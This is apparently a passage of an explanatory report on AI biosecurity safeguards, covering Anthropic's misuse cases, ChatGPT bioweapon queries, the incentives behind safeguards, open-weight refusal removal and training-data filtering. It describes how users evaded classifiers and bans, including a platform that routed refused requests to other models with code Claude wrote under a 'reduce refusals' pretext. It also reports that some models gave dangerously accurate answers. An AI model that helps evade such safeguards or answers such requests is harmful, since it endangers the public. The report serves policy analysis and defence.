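Anthropic's clearest examples of this tactic come from outside biology. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller sessions. In another case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group writing software for attack drones. Eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who looked at any one alone would have found nothing wrong.

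Reviewers can also consider who is asking and what they conceal. They can check where a login comes from, whether the email address looks machine-generated, and whether the account shares infrastructure with banned accounts. They may notice that a grant application names a military laboratory, or that a user has asked the model to keep a report vague.

The main weakness is timing, since an investigation usually begins after the model has already helped.

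### Anthropic's five cases

The users in these cases got around the controls that block access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. They used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos.

| Research | What worried Anthropic | What Claude had supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Plans to make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity, at a military institute | Nothing on the grant application, but later some editing of research documents |
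| Avian influenza | Plans to adapt the virus to mammals, by a user who hid their location and identity | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Work on immune evasion at a state-associated laboratory, through a covert reseller | A complete grant application |
| Venom toxins | State-supported work on molecules that could paralyse as well as relieve pain | Help building a catalogue of toxins and software to optimise them |
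| Redesigned toxins | State-supported work, with instructions to obscure which toxin and viral proteins it involved | Help with the redesign and with progress reports |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for *gain-of-function* research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of severe pain, and gain-of-function research on it is dual-use. The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic investigated further because of the link to a military institute.

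Monitoring uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The platform routed their traffic through the United States and used a zero-retention service to hide what they asked. Its developer had also built its own fallback, which sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The classifier alone would have stopped the application without revealing any of this.

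Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and shared its findings with governments and the affected AI companies. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using new identities to develop the platform further. Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology requests to more permissive models. The developer had told Claude that this was a way to reduce excessive refusals.

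Claude also edited documents from the chikungunya research, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The documents described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function. This could have been a disguise, or an accurate description of research that made the virus safer.

In the avian influenza case, the classifiers limited Claude's help but didn't end it. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the models mostly helped with clerical tasks. That is plausible for two of its weakest models, but the estimate is Anthropic's own, and an older Claude model had given journalists an alarming answer about a crop disease after a newer one refused.

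The classifiers mostly let the other three projects through. Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The classifier did not block the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, although knowledge of how these viruses evade immunity could also help someone make one more dangerous. Even a one-day investigation would have been too slow to prevent this help. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so the ban also cut off any whose work was harmless.

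Anthropic says its classifier worked as designed in the two toxin cases, because the classifier targets help that would let novices make known weapons. Both researchers were working on new compounds and described largely therapeutic goals, such as better painkillers. Anthropic banned them for using Claude from an unsupported region, so it did not have to decide whether the research itself broke its rules.

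Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological help is through trusted access, with some data retention. The toxin cases are good evidence for the first conclusion. The second may still be right, but it suits Anthropic, which sells trusted access and was trying to persuade customers to accept data retention.

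The report covers the most notable and novel activity Anthropic has found, so its five cases are not a representative sample. In a separate check, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

### Weapons work or ordinary research

Anthropic does not claim that any of the five users intended harm. It describes them as working scientists and says identifying them or their laboratories could put them at risk. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld their names and countries partly because it was unsure of their aims.

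A sceptic could therefore read the cases as ordinary research by people in countries where Claude isn't supported. The concealment is weaker evidence of weapons work than it first appears, because anyone using Claude from those countries has to hide their location, including cancer researchers. The instruction to obscure the toxin and viral proteins is more suspicious, but scientists also have innocent reasons to be vague about unpublished work. State funding doesn't help much to settle the question either, since governments pay for a lot of ordinary biology.

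The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* is stronger than Anthropic's own claim, but the article includes the company's reply that it had erred on the side of caution because a mistake could have such serious consequences. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that nobody announces a plan to build a biological weapon "in a comic book kind of way".

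Anthropic also argues that scientists may not know what their work is for. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research. This is a good reason not to clear a project just because the scientist seems sincere. But it isn't evidence that any of the five projects belonged to a weapons programme, because an innocent project would look the same as one whose scientists had been misled.

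The institutions and research topics together are stronger grounds for concern than the concealment. A military institute's plan to make a virus spread more easily deserves investigation even if the most likely explanation is defensive research. Anthropic concludes only that state actors of concern are covertly using Claude for significant dual-use research, not that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. The cases support that conclusion if Anthropic has identified the institutions correctly.

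Outsiders can't check whether it has, because the report leaves out the details they would need. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants the most powerful models reviewed for serious national security risks, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). An official reviewer could also examine the evidence behind a company's threat reports without making it public.

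### The people who asked ChatGPT

The users in the Wall Street Journal's investigation of OpenAI seem to have been much more direct. The newspaper's sources, who included current and former employees of the major AI companies, said that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers dangerously accurate.

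Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports, for example, that users asked about ricin, a toxin banned under international conventions, and about a form of measles that could resist the vaccine. Someone with only high-school biology could follow some of the answers.

OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons. Poisons don't spread from person to person, so the total is a poor measure of how many people sought help with the worst kind of attack. The period it covers is also unclear. Pearl says the users asked in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder says they asked over the period since then.

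That summer, OpenAI had rated GPT-5 as high-risk because it might help people with limited education create biological hazards. The Decoder reports that employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the model's rating in the autumn. New test results, for example, could justify such a change, but the reported answers would not.

OpenAI banned the users but did not report them to the authorities. It says it refers cases to law enforcement when it finds a credible real-world danger. No US law requires AI companies to disclose such questions, according to Herald Business. The decision may have been reasonable for most of the accounts, since novelists, students and curious people also ask about poisons, and reporting all of them would overwhelm the police with harmless cases. But a ban alone does not stop someone serious from continuing without ChatGPT.

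These conversations are the best available evidence that the blocks have failed in real use, because ChatGPT answered some people who asked fairly openly for dangerous help. Anthropic argues that users who state a malicious aim are often not very sophisticated. If so, some of OpenAI's users may have been like the novices the early safeguards were meant to stop, whereas Anthropic's five cases involved trained scientists. However, the news reports of the investigation do not identify anyone who acted on an answer.

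OpenAI's experience became public mainly through employees who spoke to a newspaper. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons. If that is right, Google DeepMind had not published any either, although it has a team that investigates suspicious activity on its models. Without such reports, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has more worrying users than its competitors or looks harder for them.

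### Why bans can't give a success rate

To calculate how often its safeguards succeed, a company would need to know how many people tried to misuse its models, but it knows only about those it detected. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two companies that each report 50 bans.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who attempted dangerous work | 60 | 5,000 |
| Users the company banned for it | 50 | 50 |
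| Share it caught | 83% | 1% |

The public and the companies themselves would see only the middle row. A rise in bans is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that more people are attempting misuse, that monitoring has improved, or that the classifiers have become worse at discouraging people early on.

The figures also miss any users the safeguards deterred, since someone who expects a block or a ban may never ask. The avian influenza researcher was a partial exception, because the classifiers pushed the work onto weaker models, where Anthropic could still observe it. A year without a biological attack wouldn't prove that the safeguards were working either, since such attacks were already very rare before chatbots existed.

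Some users whom a company catches switch to a competitor or come back. The chikungunya platform automatically passed refused requests to a competitor, and its operator quickly returned to Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes similar behaviour in other fields. OpenAI increasingly found malicious users who seemed to be using several companies' models, and one influence operation, probably Russian, had returned after an earlier disruption. A company could therefore count a ban as successful even if it delayed the user by only a few days.

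A company could still estimate some of what it misses by searching for the same kind of misuse in two different ways. Suppose classifier flags lead it to 40 dangerous accounts, and a separate search of login records finds 30, with 10 accounts on both lists. The flags caught 10 of the 30 accounts that the other search found, or a third. If they also caught a third of all the dangerous accounts, the total would be:

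```
40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120 dangerous accounts
40 + 30 − 10 = 60 found
120 − 60     = 60 missed
```

This calculation assumes that avoiding one search doesn't make a user more likely to avoid the other. But someone careful enough to disguise their questions will probably disguise their login too, so the true number of missed accounts would be higher than 60.

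## Competitors without the same restrictions

If one company blocks or bans someone, they can take the same question to another. In July 2026, University of Cambridge research found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in some cases to design explosive devices, according to The Irish Times. The article mentions no biological use, but it shows that an armed group can use several companies' models. A company that restricts biological help therefore bears the whole cost of its restrictions, but their benefit depends partly on what its competitors do.

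### The prisoner's dilemma

Amodei fears that safeguards could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by dropping them whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all kept them. Classifiers account for close to 5% of inference costs for some of Anthropic's models, and a competitor could lower its costs by removing its own classifiers. Most of the harm from an attack would fall on people with no connection to either company. Amodei calls this a negative externality and thinks no company can solve the problem alone.

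The table below gives an example with invented numbers. Two companies would each earn 100 a year without safeguards, and safeguards cost each of them 5. Each company that drops them adds 50 to the public's expected losses. It also adds 3 to each company's expected losses, including its own, because an attack would damage trust in the whole industry.

| | Company B keeps safeguards | Company B drops them |
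|---|---|---|
| Company A keeps safeguards | A earns 95, B earns 95, public loses 0 | A earns 92, B earns 97, public loses 50 |
| Company A drops them | A earns 97, B earns 92, public loses 50 | A earns 94, B earns 94, public loses 100 |

A earns 2 more by dropping its safeguards, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both drop them, each earns 94 instead of 95 and the public loses 100.

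This is a true prisoner's dilemma only because the companies share a little of the harm. Let c be the cost of safeguards, s the loss to each company whenever one of them drops its safeguards, and n the number of companies. The dilemma requires:

```
s < c < n × s
```

With a cost of 5 and two companies, the dilemma arises only if s is between 2.5 and 5. With ten companies, the lower limit falls to 0.5, so having more companies makes the dilemma more likely.

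If the public bore all of the harm, each company would earn 100 without safeguards, and the industry would have a financial reason to oppose any law requiring them. In a true dilemma, the companies would gain from a law that bound them all. Amodei's support for regulation is consistent with the second case, though he also has reasons unrelated to profit.

### Reasons to keep safeguards anyway

The example leaves out losses that fall only on the company that drops its safeguards, such as lawsuits, lost customers and trouble with the government. If these add up to more than 2, keeping the safeguards is the better choice whatever the competitor does.

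Liability may not be enough by itself. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance each year that a court will hold it responsible for an attack. To add an expected loss of 2, the attack would have to cost the company:

```
at a 1% chance:     2 ÷ 0.01  = 200, or two years' earnings
at a 0.1% chance:   2 ÷ 0.001 = 2,000, or twenty years' earnings
```

A company can't lose more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit works better against fairly likely harms than against very rare catastrophes. The danger from biological attacks comes mostly from very rare catastrophes.

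Business customers give AI companies reasons both to keep safeguards and to loosen them. A drug company has good reason to avoid a supplier that the public associates with an attack. It also has its own protocols for dangerous material, and Amodei said at an Anthropic event, reported by The Irish Times, that he hopes trusted access programmes can use them. But customers also dislike safeguards that inconvenience them. Anthropic softened its data retention rule after customers objected and OpenAI offered an alternative, much as the prisoner's dilemma predicts.

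Governments can quickly make weak safeguards expensive. The US export restrictions that reportedly followed doubts about Fable 5's safeguards kept the model off the market for about 18 days. The threat of such restrictions is a strong incentive to maintain good safeguards if officials treat all companies alike, but companies can't plan for restrictions that seem improvised.

Cheaper safeguards also give companies less reason to drop them. If safeguards cost 2 instead of 5 in the example, a company would keep them, because dropping them would save it 2 but lose it 3 through damage to the industry. Amodei says that Anthropic will continue to make its classifiers more efficient and that companies might share such advances. But this lowers only the computing cost, and a company may lose more money when biologists leave because the model won't answer than it spends on running the classifier.

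So far, the largest US companies have kept their blocks. OpenAI adopted similar protections within weeks of Anthropic, and in xAI's own tests, its models still refuse most sensitive dual-use questions, even though the company advertises itself as less restrictive. Competition seems to have affected how much biology each company blocks and how long it keeps records, but not whether it has safeguards.

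### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, even if its competitors carried on. Pausing would have cost far more than a classifier. In February 2026, it dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

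A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped and a less careful company released an equally capable model a few months later, Anthropic would have lost its customers without making the public much safer. The weakness of the new policy is that it allows Anthropic to continue when the race is closest, which is also when companies are under the most pressure to skimp on safety.

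The retreat shows that Anthropic will give up a safety commitment if competition makes it burdensome enough. The company's biology classifiers are much less of a burden, so the retreat isn't evidence that it would give them up too. Anthropic broadened the classifiers four months later, when it launched Fable 5.

### How the companies compare

The table summarises each company's known safeguards and the most important information that it had not published.

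| Company | Known biology safeguards | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifiers, account monitoring and vetted access. The public Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research. | How many harmful requests its latest classifiers miss |
| OpenAI | Refusal training, a two-tier monitor, account review and vetted access | Error rates for its latest monitors |
| Google DeepMind | Classifiers, account monitoring and vetted access | What the classifiers block and who qualifies for access |
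| xAI | Refusal training, with filters on some products. Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of sensitive dual-use questions. | Which products have the filters |
| Meta | Llama Guard 4, a classifier that developers can choose to run | Detailed biology tests for Llama 4, its 2025 model |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot | Some trained refusals, as of 2025 | Any biology tests by DeepSeek or Alibaba, as of June 2025 |

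The last two rows rest on older evidence than the others. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no biology tests from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and they found Meta's testing of Llama 4 less thorough than OpenAI's. The two Chinese developers may have published tests since then. A company can also block dangerous requests without publishing tests, so finding none doesn't prove that it lacks safeguards.

The Chinese models had some refusal training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba for OpenAI. The researchers had to use jailbreaks on one set of questions about biological threats because the models refused to answer. Those refusals don't show how well the training would hold up against a skilled attacker.

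Outside tests are much better at comparing models' abilities than their refusals. A public dashboard from SecureBio covers the biology scores of nine companies' models over more than three years, and the best models now outscore human experts. In April 2026, SecureBio also tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, and the models beat every expert score on its knowledge tests. Neither project measures the blocks that ordinary users encounter.

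Cisco compared several companies' models but gave no separate results for biological weapons. So a buyer or regulator who wants to know whether Grok's biology safeguards are weaker than Claude's still has to rely mainly on each company's own test, which uses its own questions.

### Why a downloaded model is different

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifier, because they run the model on a computer they control or rent. The company also has no account to review or ban, and it cannot withdraw copies that people already have.

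Developers can still train the model to refuse, because refusals are part of the model itself. But users can undo this by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. People have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, as Wallace and colleagues note, so a user may not need to do this training themselves.

Some businesses that run open-weight models want to screen for misuse. They must rely on classifiers such as those LatchBio tested, which often blocked ordinary research and missed disguised threats.

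### How long a block keeps an ability scarce

Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It measured the gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability into one score. An earlier estimate of its own was three months.

Four months is an average, so an open-weight model may take more or less time to match a particular closed one. The table shows two of the first models that Anthropic and OpenAI restricted because of biological risks, with their scores from Epoch AI's index.

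| Restricted model | Score | Open-weight model with a higher score | Score | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 143.4 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 145.8 | 2 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.6 | 8 months |

These times are approximate because the uncertainty ranges overlap for both pairs. They also depend on which models are compared. Kimi K2.6 came eight months after GPT-5 but only five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher than Kimi.

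Public tests may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, compares results on public and private tests and argues that the gap is almost twice what the public tests show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The gap also varies by field. In cybersecurity, it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

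None of these figures measures biological ability. AISI has tested two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but its published results are about cyberattacks. A similar test of biological ability would be more useful for judging the blocks than any general index, because a model could catch up in coding and mathematics while remaining weaker at virology.

If biology follows the general pattern, a block on a closed model keeps a particular ability scarce for two months to a year. This would only delay the risk, but the delay could be valuable if governments used it to require screening of DNA orders or to improve their detection of outbreaks.

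The blocks are also still somewhat useful after an open-weight model catches up. Most people use a few popular chatbots, and an impulsive or unskilled attacker may never look for an alternative. Running a large model takes either expensive hardware or a hosting company, which may have its own rules. These obstacles are small for the well-resourced groups that Anthropic now worries about. Against them, the blocks mainly restrict access to abilities that closed models have gained in the past several months.

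### OpenAI's attack on its own open-weight model

OpenAI faced this problem before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build such a model from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% without reducing its general ability. They then trained it on biology tasks and web browsing, because earlier work at OpenAI had shown that browsing substantially improves results on biological risk tests.

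The altered model scored much higher on several of those tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on a test of practical knowledge, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

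OpenAI had judged that o3 was below its High threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold either, even after this training, and OpenAI released it.

This was a more demanding test than checking whether the released model refuses, and other developers of open-weight models could copy it. But it may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small datasets and simple tools and did not try to restore the biology that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

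The comparison with other open-weight models was also uneven, because the researchers gave only gpt-oss the extra training. Its competitors might have improved just as much. If so, attackers already had similar options, which would support OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little to the existing danger. But it would also mean that the existing danger was greater than the comparison showed.

Judging each release only by what it adds creates another version of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ten companies in turn release an open-weight model that scores 2 points higher than the best one available. Each can truthfully say its own model made little difference, but together they have raised the best available score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute level of risk. They expect that even small open-weight models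 may eventually reach the High threshold.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals is easy because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. A developer could instead try to keep the model from learning the material. OpenAI did some of this for gpt-oss by filtering out hazardous biosecurity text and roughly halving the data from several biology collections. The halving had no clear effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI trained without that reduction.

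In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried a stricter approach. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training data. Their filter first searched each document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. If a document contained at least two, a small classifier determined whether to remove it. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the term search, more than 8% of the total.

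The filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions related to biological threats, and no better than chance on one type of test. Their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the missing material back to the models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text, while methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within several hundred steps. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands.

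A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can still use a fact it never learned if the user pastes in a paper that contains it or lets the model search the web. O'Brien and colleagues could prevent this with another technique, which disrupts how the model processes harmful text. But none of their defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant papers.

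Their models were also small, hadn't been trained as chatbots, and were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless knowledge. The results don't show whether filtering would stop a much more capable model from working out the missing biology from the rest of its knowledge.

Filtering takes little computing power, but it withholds the same knowledge from vaccine researchers as from attackers. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database of the missing material. Other researchers have tried concentrating the knowledge in one part of the model, which the developer can remove before releasing the model to the public. Either method could create a division like Anthropic's between Fable and Mythos without relying only on a classifier.

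### Later tests of filtering

The strongest challenge to *Deep Ignorance* concerns the cost of reversing it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one retraining run of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used would take about 10 hours on a single advanced chip:

```
10 hours × $5 per hour = $50
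```

This assumes that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be the main obstacle, and point out that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create. Truly dangerous data would probably be harder to collect. But only one person has to collect it, because they can then share the retrained model with others.

Maiwald and colleagues also filtered viral proteins out of the training data for protein models, which predict the properties of proteins and which developers usually release with open weights. On a viral task, the largest filtered model improved with size only 36% as much as an unfiltered model did, while its improvement on other proteins was almost unaffected. Most of the effect came from one family of viruses, so the filter worked much better for some viruses than for others.

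Retraining restored the lost ability for at most about $80. The cost rose with model size, which is encouraging, but it was still trivial for anyone with the necessary data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar weakness in Evo 2, an open-weight genetics model whose developers had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data.

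In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. They argue that the models' apparent resistance may come from how their parameters are scaled rather than from the missing data. This scaling affects how quickly the models can be retrained but not the answers they give.

Rathi and Radford (2026) report more hopeful results in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous biology, and removed individual words and word fragments from the training data. This did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep than removing whole documents. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. For the largest, it slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing would have.

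In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by suppressing medical knowledge while training a 1-billion-parameter model. Reversing this took more than 20 times as much retraining text as reversing filtering alone. If the original cost were $50 and rose in proportion, this would cost about $1,000. That might discourage a casual user, but not a funded group.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering training data as promising for open-weight models, but warns that filtering very large datasets can be expensive, that filters make mistakes, and that they can lower the quality of the remaining data. Filtering seems to work better for a broad field of knowledge than for a narrow behaviour, but removing a broad field also removes more of what legitimate biologists need.

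### Laws that require disclosure and laws that require blocking

Amodei thinks preventing a race to drop safeguards may ultimately require government action. Several laws and agreements now apply to the largest AI companies, but most require a company to describe or check its safeguards and let the company decide what to block.

| Measure | What it mainly asks of companies | Does it require a block on biological help? |
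|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties to publish and report | No |
| EU code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks, including help with biological weapons | Not specifically, though safeguards must be adequate |
| Illinois's audit rules | Let outsiders check the company's safety practices | No |
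| White House accord, September 2026 | Maintain internal controls and appoint an outside auditor | No |

SB 53 makes companies publish documents and gives their promises some legal force. A company that promised to screen for weapons help and then secretly stopped could face a penalty, though it probably would not if it openly rewrote the promise. Companies can still drop safeguards, but the law makes it harder to do so quietly, which should increase the damage to their reputations.

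Amodei notes that the main legal duties in California and New York apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. This threshold spares start-ups the paperwork, but it could also exempt a small developer that releases a powerful open-weight model. Such a release might add more biological risk than another closed model from a large company.

The EU code comes closest to requiring companies to block help with biological weapons. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that found its model could help people make biological weapons would have to reduce that risk, but it could choose a classifier, restricted access or another safeguard and argue that this was enough.

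Audits address a different weakness, which is that companies mostly judge their own safeguards. An auditor could find that a classifier misses far more than the company claims, or that someone has switched it off for some customers. But a company whose policy allows a wide range of biological help could still pass an audit against that policy.

The White House accord is legally the weakest of these measures. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit. But Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed it, so several direct competitors have made the same commitments. In the example of the two companies, such an agreement helps only if a company would lose more by breaking it than the 2 it gains.

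A law requiring companies to screen for a defined set of weapons-related requests could impose that cost directly through fines. Amodei prefers to start with disclosure, because badly designed rules can do damage and companies are still learning what is reasonable to require. He thinks the time for a targeted law on biological weapons "may be approaching soon".

National laws would still not cover foreign developers. Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI but considers biological weapons a possible exception, because even dictatorships do not want a major bioterrorist attack and countries have already agreed treaties against such weapons. An agreement would have to cover open-weight models before their release, because governments cannot recall downloaded copies.
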